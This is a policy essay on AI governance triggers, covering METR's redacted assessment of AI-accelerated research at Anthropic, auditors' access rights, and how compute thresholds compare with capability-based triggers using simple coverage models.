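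Access is a harder problem than payment. METR pointed out that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Different payment models would not change that, because even an unpaid auditor can lose access.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so it is unknown whether the result would have been embarrassing. The check had little to do with the acceleration threshold, but its removal shows that Anthropic controlled the scope of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the things an auditor should see.

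### An estimate on both sides of the threshold

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Retellings could easily leave out much of this caution. In its summary of an Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentions neither the range nor the restriction to well-specified tasks.

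The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

Anyone who builds such an index also has to decide how much harder some tasks are than others. The wider the gap they assume between the hardest tasks and the next hardest, the more a model appears to improve when it starts to solve the hardest ones. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions of this kind, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

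METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warned that Anthropic's models were close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further progress.

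The index could not reliably distinguish a modest acceleration, such as 1.3, from a doubling. The main interval excludes 1.3, but the wider range includes both 1.3 and 2. METR was confident in "about twice" partly because of other evidence, which readers could not see.

Even with an exact figure, it might have been unclear whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR measured progress against an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, as METR thought possible, that period would have lowered the average and made the later speed-up look larger.

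METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If progress had doubled and a fifth of the increase came from other causes, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2). That is below the threshold on a strict reading of the policy's comparison with progress without AI. If progress had tripled, the same calculation would give 2.1, just above the threshold.

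Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, read only the public version of the report and reached a firmer conclusion. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. As Cotra summarizes the policy, an assessor compares current progress only with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and then judges whether AI is a plausible cause. People who agree on every number could therefore still disagree about whether the trigger has been met.

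The same is true of informal Slack polls in which staff reported, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Whether such a speedup is consistent with a doubling of overall progress depends on how much researchers' time contributes to progress.

Cotra worked this out in three steps:

1. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up. They would have to improve about two to three times as fast as they used to.
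2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the required speed-up in labour may be about ten times.

On this calculation, a 12-fold speed-up in labour is enough to double the pace of overall progress. But in April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take about a 40-fold speed-up. If the relation behind that estimate still held, a 12-fold speed-up would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Measurements of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms had improved might help decide between the two, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

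### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

| Evidence | What METR had | What the public has |
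|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August estimate | The private version, with its doubts | "Not yet by a factor of 2", until METR's findings in November |
| Index scores of unreleased models | Anthropic's scores, but not the models | A chart and METR's estimates of the trend |
| Algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts | Internal data and explanations from staff | A description of what is missing |
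| Division of computing power between capabilities and safety | No conclusion, because Anthropic dropped the check | The fact that Anthropic dropped it |

Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might help rivals speed up.

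Anthropic has a real safety argument for withholding details. The threshold exists because very fast AI progress is dangerous, and a detailed account of what sped Anthropic up could help its rivals do the same. But the argument would also cover much that a company might want to hide for commercial reasons, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular omission. METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

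Redactions can also mislead readers even when each one is justified. Suppose six of an auditor's ten findings suggest that progress has doubled and four suggest that it hasn't. If the company removes five of the six as trade secrets, readers will see one finding for a doubling and four against. METR had some protection against this because it controlled its own conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

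The redacted pages may not contain proof of acceleration. Cotra describes them as further support for it, but METR wrote that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing everything might not have resolved these ambiguities, but outside experts could have debated them, and someone might have spotted a mistake that METR missed.

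METR's other work shows that readers don't always have to rely on an auditor this heavily. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could see what had been removed.

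Such statements take little effort to make, and readers can see from them how much they are taking on trust. Readers still have to rely on the auditor's honesty, but a false statement would be risky because staff at both organisations would know it was false.

### A threshold met by expectation

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR published its assessment on November 5. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on how fast it was progressing overall and on what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen current ones do.

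The earlier filing shows that Anthropic was already close to the decision, so the order of events doesn't prove that METR forced it. Nobody outside the company can say how much the assessment contributed.

An expectation is harder to check than an observation. If Anthropic had based its decision on observed progress, an auditor could have compared that progress with test scores, as METR did with the index. But a company's expectation is a belief held by a few senior people. An auditor can look for evidence of that belief in forecasts, budgets and plans for new models, but different teams may have made different forecasts. The auditor then has to find out which one the decision-makers believed.

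If Anthropic's progress slows in 2027, its forecast may still have been reasonable in November 2026. The company might even have slowed down because it took the forecast seriously. For outsiders to score the forecast, Anthropic would have to give a rate, a way of measuring it and a date.

A company gains little by falsely declaring that it has crossed a safety threshold, so announcements like Anthropic's are not the ones that most need checking. The worrying case is a developer that privately expects its progress to double, tells the public that it has observed no doubling, and says nothing about its expectations. Its statement could be entirely true, and only an auditor with the internal forecasts could show that the trigger should have fired. Anthropic redacted forecasts, among other details, from METR's assessment.

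Anthropic's policy guarantees outside review only when a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic maintained in November that its newest model did not. So on a literal reading, that announcement alone did not entitle anyone to a review. Anthropic may well arrange one anyway, as it has before.

### Access by invitation and access by right

METR gained access to Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic has since extended more invitations. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

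Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. It linked the programme to a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

A company that invites an auditor in can give it very deep access. METR saw more of Anthropic's research data than SB 53 lets any California agency routinely demand. But the company chooses the auditor and can end its access. A developer with something serious to hide would probably not invite METR, so Anthropic's openness is weak evidence about what an auditor would find at a less open company.

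In late November, the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science requested the full METR assessment. Anthropic declined on December 4, again saying that the redacted material could accelerate other developers. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee doing essential scrutiny.

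Byrne is right that the two are different. A secret can't help Anthropic's rivals if the people who learn it keep it to themselves. Anthropic could reply that politicians and their staff are more likely than a small team of auditors to leak the data, and would struggle to interpret it. To limit leaks, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few people read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The committee could bring a technical adviser to help interpret the data.

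Commons committees have a formal power to call for documents, but it is hard to enforce against a company whose records are mostly in California. The US Congress is in a stronger position because it can issue subpoenas. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that this required redactions, urged Congress to subpoena the company for the full report and for whatever else its leaders know.

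Among regulators, the European Commission has the clearest right to request the evidence, and it could ask for the data underlying METR's report as well as the report itself. Its promise to keep trade secrets confidential largely addresses Anthropic's objection to publication. Its right is less certain for a model that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market.

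California's law, SB 53, offers less. Its rule that developers keep unredacted documents doesn't cover the November assessment, because METR wrote it. The state's Attorney General could investigate a suspected violation but would need a reason to suspect one. Nothing in the public version of the August report indicated how close the private estimate was to two.

By early December, members of Congress had proposed stronger measures, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. That could be too late for a threshold about research inside the company, because a model may speed up the development of its successor for months before the developer applies to release it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Their position would be much like that of METR's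 team, except that the company could not make them leave. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would make about as much progress in that time as it previously made in three years.

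## Should checkability count when a trigger is chosen?

Checkability should not be the only criterion for choosing a trigger, because triggers exist to find dangerous models, and a figure that outsiders can easily confirm may be a poor guide to danger. A regulator with the right records can confirm a declared amount of training compute fairly well, but has little chance of confirming that a model would not help a terrorist. Choosing on checkability alone would therefore make compute the input to every trigger.

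### Why an uncheckable trigger may bind weakly

The argument for favouring checkable inputs has four steps:

1. Developers gain by reporting a figure below the threshold.
2. Nobody punishes a false report that nobody discovers.
3. Companies won't bear the cost of safeguards if they can't see their rivals bearing it too.
4. A trigger that outsiders can't check will therefore do little to change what developers do.

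Developers gain by staying below a threshold, because crossing it can mean weeks of delay and a lot of extra computation. But they may still report their figures honestly. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it, "with a good chance of them eventually getting caught". The chance of getting caught is good for a large training run, which leaves traces with chip suppliers and cloud companies, but much lower for an executive's opinion of what a model can do.

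Most misleading reports would probably come from judgment calls rather than lies. A developer can pick the more convenient of two defensible rules for counting synthetic data, or stop improving its prompts once a test score looks acceptable. Honest people do such things without noticing, and the more an input depends on judgment, the more room there is for this. A rule also has to work for the least scrupulous developer it covers, and the candour of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is weak evidence of how candid others will be.

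A regulator can't fine a developer for a false report it never discovers, but the developer faces other risks. If a model contributes to a disaster, the victims may sue, and a court may order the developer to hand over its records. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat a model's training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, which would be a problem for a company that had hidden the true figure. A company that misleads a regulator also risks its reputation with customers and staff. But these risks still depend on someone discovering the false report, perhaps years later. Liability is also weakest for the worst disasters, where the damage could exceed the company's assets.

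Some simple arithmetic shows how much the chance of discovery matters. Suppose a false report is worth G to a developer, and a developer that is caught loses that gain and pays a penalty P. If the chance of discovery is d, lying pays on average when:

(1 − d) × G > d × P

If a lie has a 90% chance of being discovered, a penalty of one-ninth of the gain is enough to deter it, but at a 10% chance the penalty has to be nine times the gain. At 10%, California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only lies worth less than about $110,000. Every company large enough to need a safety framework there takes in more than $1.3 million a day. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would deter lies worth up to about a day's sales at a 10% chance of discovery and up to just over three months' sales at 90%.

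Companies say that competition limits what they can do alone. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had written much of what he asked for into law a year earlier.

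However, companies sometimes accept a disadvantage without seeing their rivals do the same, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August. They also don't need to inspect one another if they trust a regulator to treat everyone alike. Firms pay tax without seeing their competitors' returns because they expect the tax office to check those returns. Competition is therefore a good reason for regulators to be able to check an input, but a weaker reason for rivals to do so. Giving rivals the evidence could also help them catch up.

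Even an uncheckable trigger can have some effect. Employees who have read their company's policy can object when managers ignore it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards partly because of a trial whose result the public could not have disproved. But this effect depends on a company having conscientious staff and listening to them, and the companies that most need a binding rule may lack such staff or ignore them.

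### How well training compute tracks danger

The main objection to favouring checkable inputs is that they may be irrelevant to risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made this case against compute in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed number to work, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over another figure.

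Hooker's most striking examples are small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But these examples compare models by size, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than its size suggests.

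Some of her other points apply directly to compute. Two models with the same training compute get the same rating even if only one has had safety training. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, for example by having it reason in steps. Hooker cites research, also cited by Heim and Koessler, that estimates the gains from such techniques as equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

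Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but there are exceptions at every stage. Their main reply to Hooker is that a crude measure is good enough to select models for testing, as long as the tests decide which safeguards apply. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

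Later developments have partly tested that expectation. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways of training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks, including coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

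A tenfold saving equals the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. Heim and Koessler had suggested that regulators could leave a margin of about that size for future improvements, which would have just covered the saving. Epoch called its estimate rough and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, because the company could not keep expanding the new kind of training so quickly for much more than a year.

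A larger study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers the period just before most of this change. It compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance for the top-scoring models, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809.

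The two results are consistent because the compute behind the best models grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which far outweighed any differences in efficiency. Efficiency matters much more between models with similar compute. Even after allowing for the developer and the release date, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's.

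Compute also becomes a worse guide to any fixed level of ability over time. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any ability that appears in the leading models will probably be widely available within a year, because open models that run on a personal computer are close behind.

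Compute is therefore a reasonably good way to find the models most likely to show a new ability first, but a poor way to find every model that has it later. Erben and colleagues recommend using it only for the first purpose, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Some evidence suggests small developers will find it harder to catch up than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer (the design behind most current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. A developer that kept its training run small to stay below a threshold would miss much of that benefit. But the result relies on extrapolation and covers only pre-training, so it doesn't rule out the large gains that Mertens and colleagues found in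 small models, some of which may have been trained on the outputs of larger ones.

Evidence is scarcest for the newest models. Mertens and colleagues left out models trained to reason. When they added the ten they had data for, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no estimates of their compute. The public can't measure how well compute predicts ability without knowing how much compute the best models used.

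### Staying below the threshold

Developers may also change what they build to stay below a threshold. Hooker relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Her example is President Biden's executive order, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A developer could keep the share of biological data below 50% to qualify for the general threshold, which was 1,000 times higher, and the model might still be good at biology. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the developer would have reported every figure correctly.

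*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques for building a highly capable model below a compute threshold, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing parts of other models
- expanding an existing model
- using more computation when the model answers questions

According to *Beyond Training*, an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries each problem many times. None of the laws the paper reviewed bases a duty on such computation after training.

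*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more computation per answer. A law could count the computation used to produce answers towards its threshold, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model, so a regulator would have to check customers as well as developers.

Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company that improves someone else's model will therefore rarely use a third of the original model's training compute, the point at which the EU treats it as the developer. Distillation also takes little compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art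 models.

Other inputs may be even easier to manipulate than training compute. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that keeps the same methods can't reduce training compute without making the model less capable, but might be able to lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without much affecting what it can do. The risk of manipulation is a reason not to rely on compute alone, but it doesn't mean a benchmark score would be a better choice.

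A successful check can also falsely reassure people. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and a compute trigger catches seven of them. A perfect audit would confirm all 100 compute figures, including those of the three dangerous models below the threshold. Officials or customers who took this to mean that those three were safe might be less careful than if they knew nobody had checked. A regulator who monitored only compute would also have had no warning of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, which did not come from faster growth in training compute.

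### A model of coverage

Relevance and checkability can be combined in a simple model. Let s be the share of dangerous models that an input would catch if developers reported it honestly. Let m be the chance that the developer of such a model misreports the input, and d the chance that someone detects this in time. The trigger fails to catch one of these models only if the developer misreports and nobody detects it, so:

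effective coverage = s × (1 − m × (1 − d))

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training-compute threshold to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, which keeps d high, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous, which keeps s high.

In an invented example, a checkable input would catch 70% of dangerous models if developers were honest (s = 0.7), and a check would detect 90% of misreporting (d = 0.9). A more relevant input has s = 0.9 but d = 0.1. Nobody knows the real values, and measuring s would require a complete list of dangerous models.

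The two inputs have equal coverage when:

0.7 × (1 − 0.1m) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.9m)

This gives m = 0.2 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.27. The checkable input catches more dangerous models than the relevant one if developers misreport more often than that, and fewer if they misreport less often.

| Chance of misreporting (m) | Checkable input (d = 0.9) | Relevant input (d = 0.1) | Relevant input with more access (d = 0.6) |
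|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.27 | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 72% |
| 0.69 | 65% | 34% | 65% |
| 1 | 63% | 9% | 54% |

The last column shows what happens if a rule gives outsiders enough access to raise the chance of detection to 60%. The checkable input then catches more dangerous models than the relevant input only if developers misreport more than about 69% of the time. If the chance of detection reached 70%, the relevant input would catch at least as many however often developers misreported.

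So far m has been fixed, but developers are less likely to misreport if they expect to be caught. Suppose m = 1 − d, so that a developer with no chance of being caught always misreports and one certain to be caught never does. The checkable input then catches 69% of dangerous models, while the relevant input catches 17% with little access and 76% with more. The relevant input now needs only about a 52% chance of detection to match the checkable one.

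Optimising against an input reduces s rather than d. If developers learned to build dangerous models below the compute threshold, and s fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the relevant input would be better until m reached about 0.53, even with little access.

The model uses the same m for both inputs at a given detection rate, but m is probably higher for a measure that depends on judgment, because developers have more room to shade their reports without lying. This is a reason to favour the checkable input.

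### Triggers that combine inputs

A trigger can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm by imposing strict duties on a harmless one. Rules that use more than one input usually reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

| When the strict duties apply | Error it mainly reduces | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| The model exceeds a compute threshold and then shows a dangerous ability in tests | False alarms | Misses |
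| The model exceeds a compute threshold or shows a dangerous ability | Misses | False alarms |
| The model exceeds a compute threshold, unless the developer shows that it is an exception | False alarms | Misses, if the developer's evidence is poor |
| Always, unless the developer shows that the model is below the threshold | Misses | False alarms |

Heim and Koessler favour a compute filter followed by capability tests, on the principle that a cruder measure should trigger duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse. A developer that exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine the lasting safeguards. The developer might have to take some precautions in the meantime, but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly carries out a full ecological risk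 assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level.

Filtering models by compute saves a lot of work. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of unnecessary evaluations and would ruin many startups. With the filter, the regulator also knows which models to examine and can demand access to them before the tests begin.

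But with two stages, a dangerous model can be missed at either one. In particular, nobody would test a small but dangerous model that the compute filter had missed. Suppose developers misreport half the time, and the tests have the same coverage as the relevant input with more access. The filter would catch 67% of dangerous models, and the tests would catch 72% of those. If the two kinds of miss are independent, the two stages together would catch 48% of dangerous models, which is less than either input would catch alone.

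A trigger that either of two inputs can set off solves this problem. Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above a compute threshold and also models with similar capabilities. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that a distilled model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP might still count as having high-impact capabilities based on benchmarks and other indicators.

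With the same invented figures, an either-input trigger would catch 91% of dangerous models if the misses were independent. If the compute threshold also missed every model the tests missed, the trigger would catch 72%. The true figure is probably in between, because a developer willing to misreport one input may well misreport the other. False alarms would become more common. If the compute threshold wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models and the tests wrongly flagged 10%, the combined rule could flag up to 30%. The capability tests are also of little use unless someone runs them on models below the compute threshold.

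The AI Act's compute threshold creates a presumption that the developer can rebut. This spares harmless large models, and a developer gains nothing by keeping quiet about what its model can do. But the developer's evidence can mislead, since a low test score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. The Commission could guard against this by accepting only test results that its own evaluators have reproduced with tools and a budget of their choice.

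A stricter rule would impose the duties on every model it covers unless the developer proves them unnecessary. The policy under which Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 was close to this. Such a rule would give a developer good reason to grant outsiders access, because evidence that outsiders can't check wouldn't count in the developer's favour.

If this rule requires proof that a model lacks an ability under every possible condition, no developer can meet it, and the strict duties would apply to everyone. If the developer judges its own proof, as Anthropic did, the rule may become a formality. A workable standard would be narrower. For example, it could require that independent testers with full access and a stated budget have tried and failed to get the model to perform a particular task.

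Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year, a regulator would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. Brundage and colleagues also use a relative definition, covering systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Such rules don't become outdated as methods improve, so over time they miss fewer systems than a fixed threshold does.

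A relative threshold is harder to check than a fixed one because a model's rank depends on the other models' figures as well as its own. If one company hid its best model, a less dangerous one might take its place on the list. Developers would also find it hard to know before training whether a model would qualify, and some safeguards, such as protection against theft, need to be ready by then.

### Choosing an input or demanding access

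How well outsiders can check an input depends partly on what the rule lets them see. The UK's AI Security Institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but an ordinary customer could not. Before rejecting a relevant input because outsiders can't check it, a legislator should ask what access would let them check it.

The coverage model gives a rough idea of how much access is enough. With the checkable input unchanged, the relevant one needs the following chance of detection to match it:

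| Chance of misreporting | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% |

Occasional inspections may be enough if developers are mostly honest, but otherwise the rule needs something closer to permanent access to staff, records and unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues did not think any auditor could yet rule out serious deception, so 70% may be unrealistic today against a developer determined to cheat.

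Giving more people access to a company's methods or a dangerous biology protocol also increases the risk of leaks, and few people have the expertise to make use of what they see. A regulator could reasonably require such access from the few companies with the most capable models, but not from hundreds of smaller ones.

In some cases, giving outsiders more access can't make up for a poor choice of input. Before training starts there is no model to test, so a rule that applies then must rely on something known in advance, such as planned compute. Even an inspector who sees every document in a company may be unable to tell how fast its research would have gone without AI.

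For early and inexpensive duties, such as notifying a regulator, legislators should therefore usually choose the input that outsiders can check most easily, because these duties need to cover many developers and a false alarm does little harm. For expensive safeguards at a few leading companies, they should choose the most relevant input and then demand enough access to check it. If no amount of access would be enough, the rule should state what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a law based on Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research could give an auditor the right to see the internal evidence, and could treat the threshold as met whenever the auditor could not rule it out.
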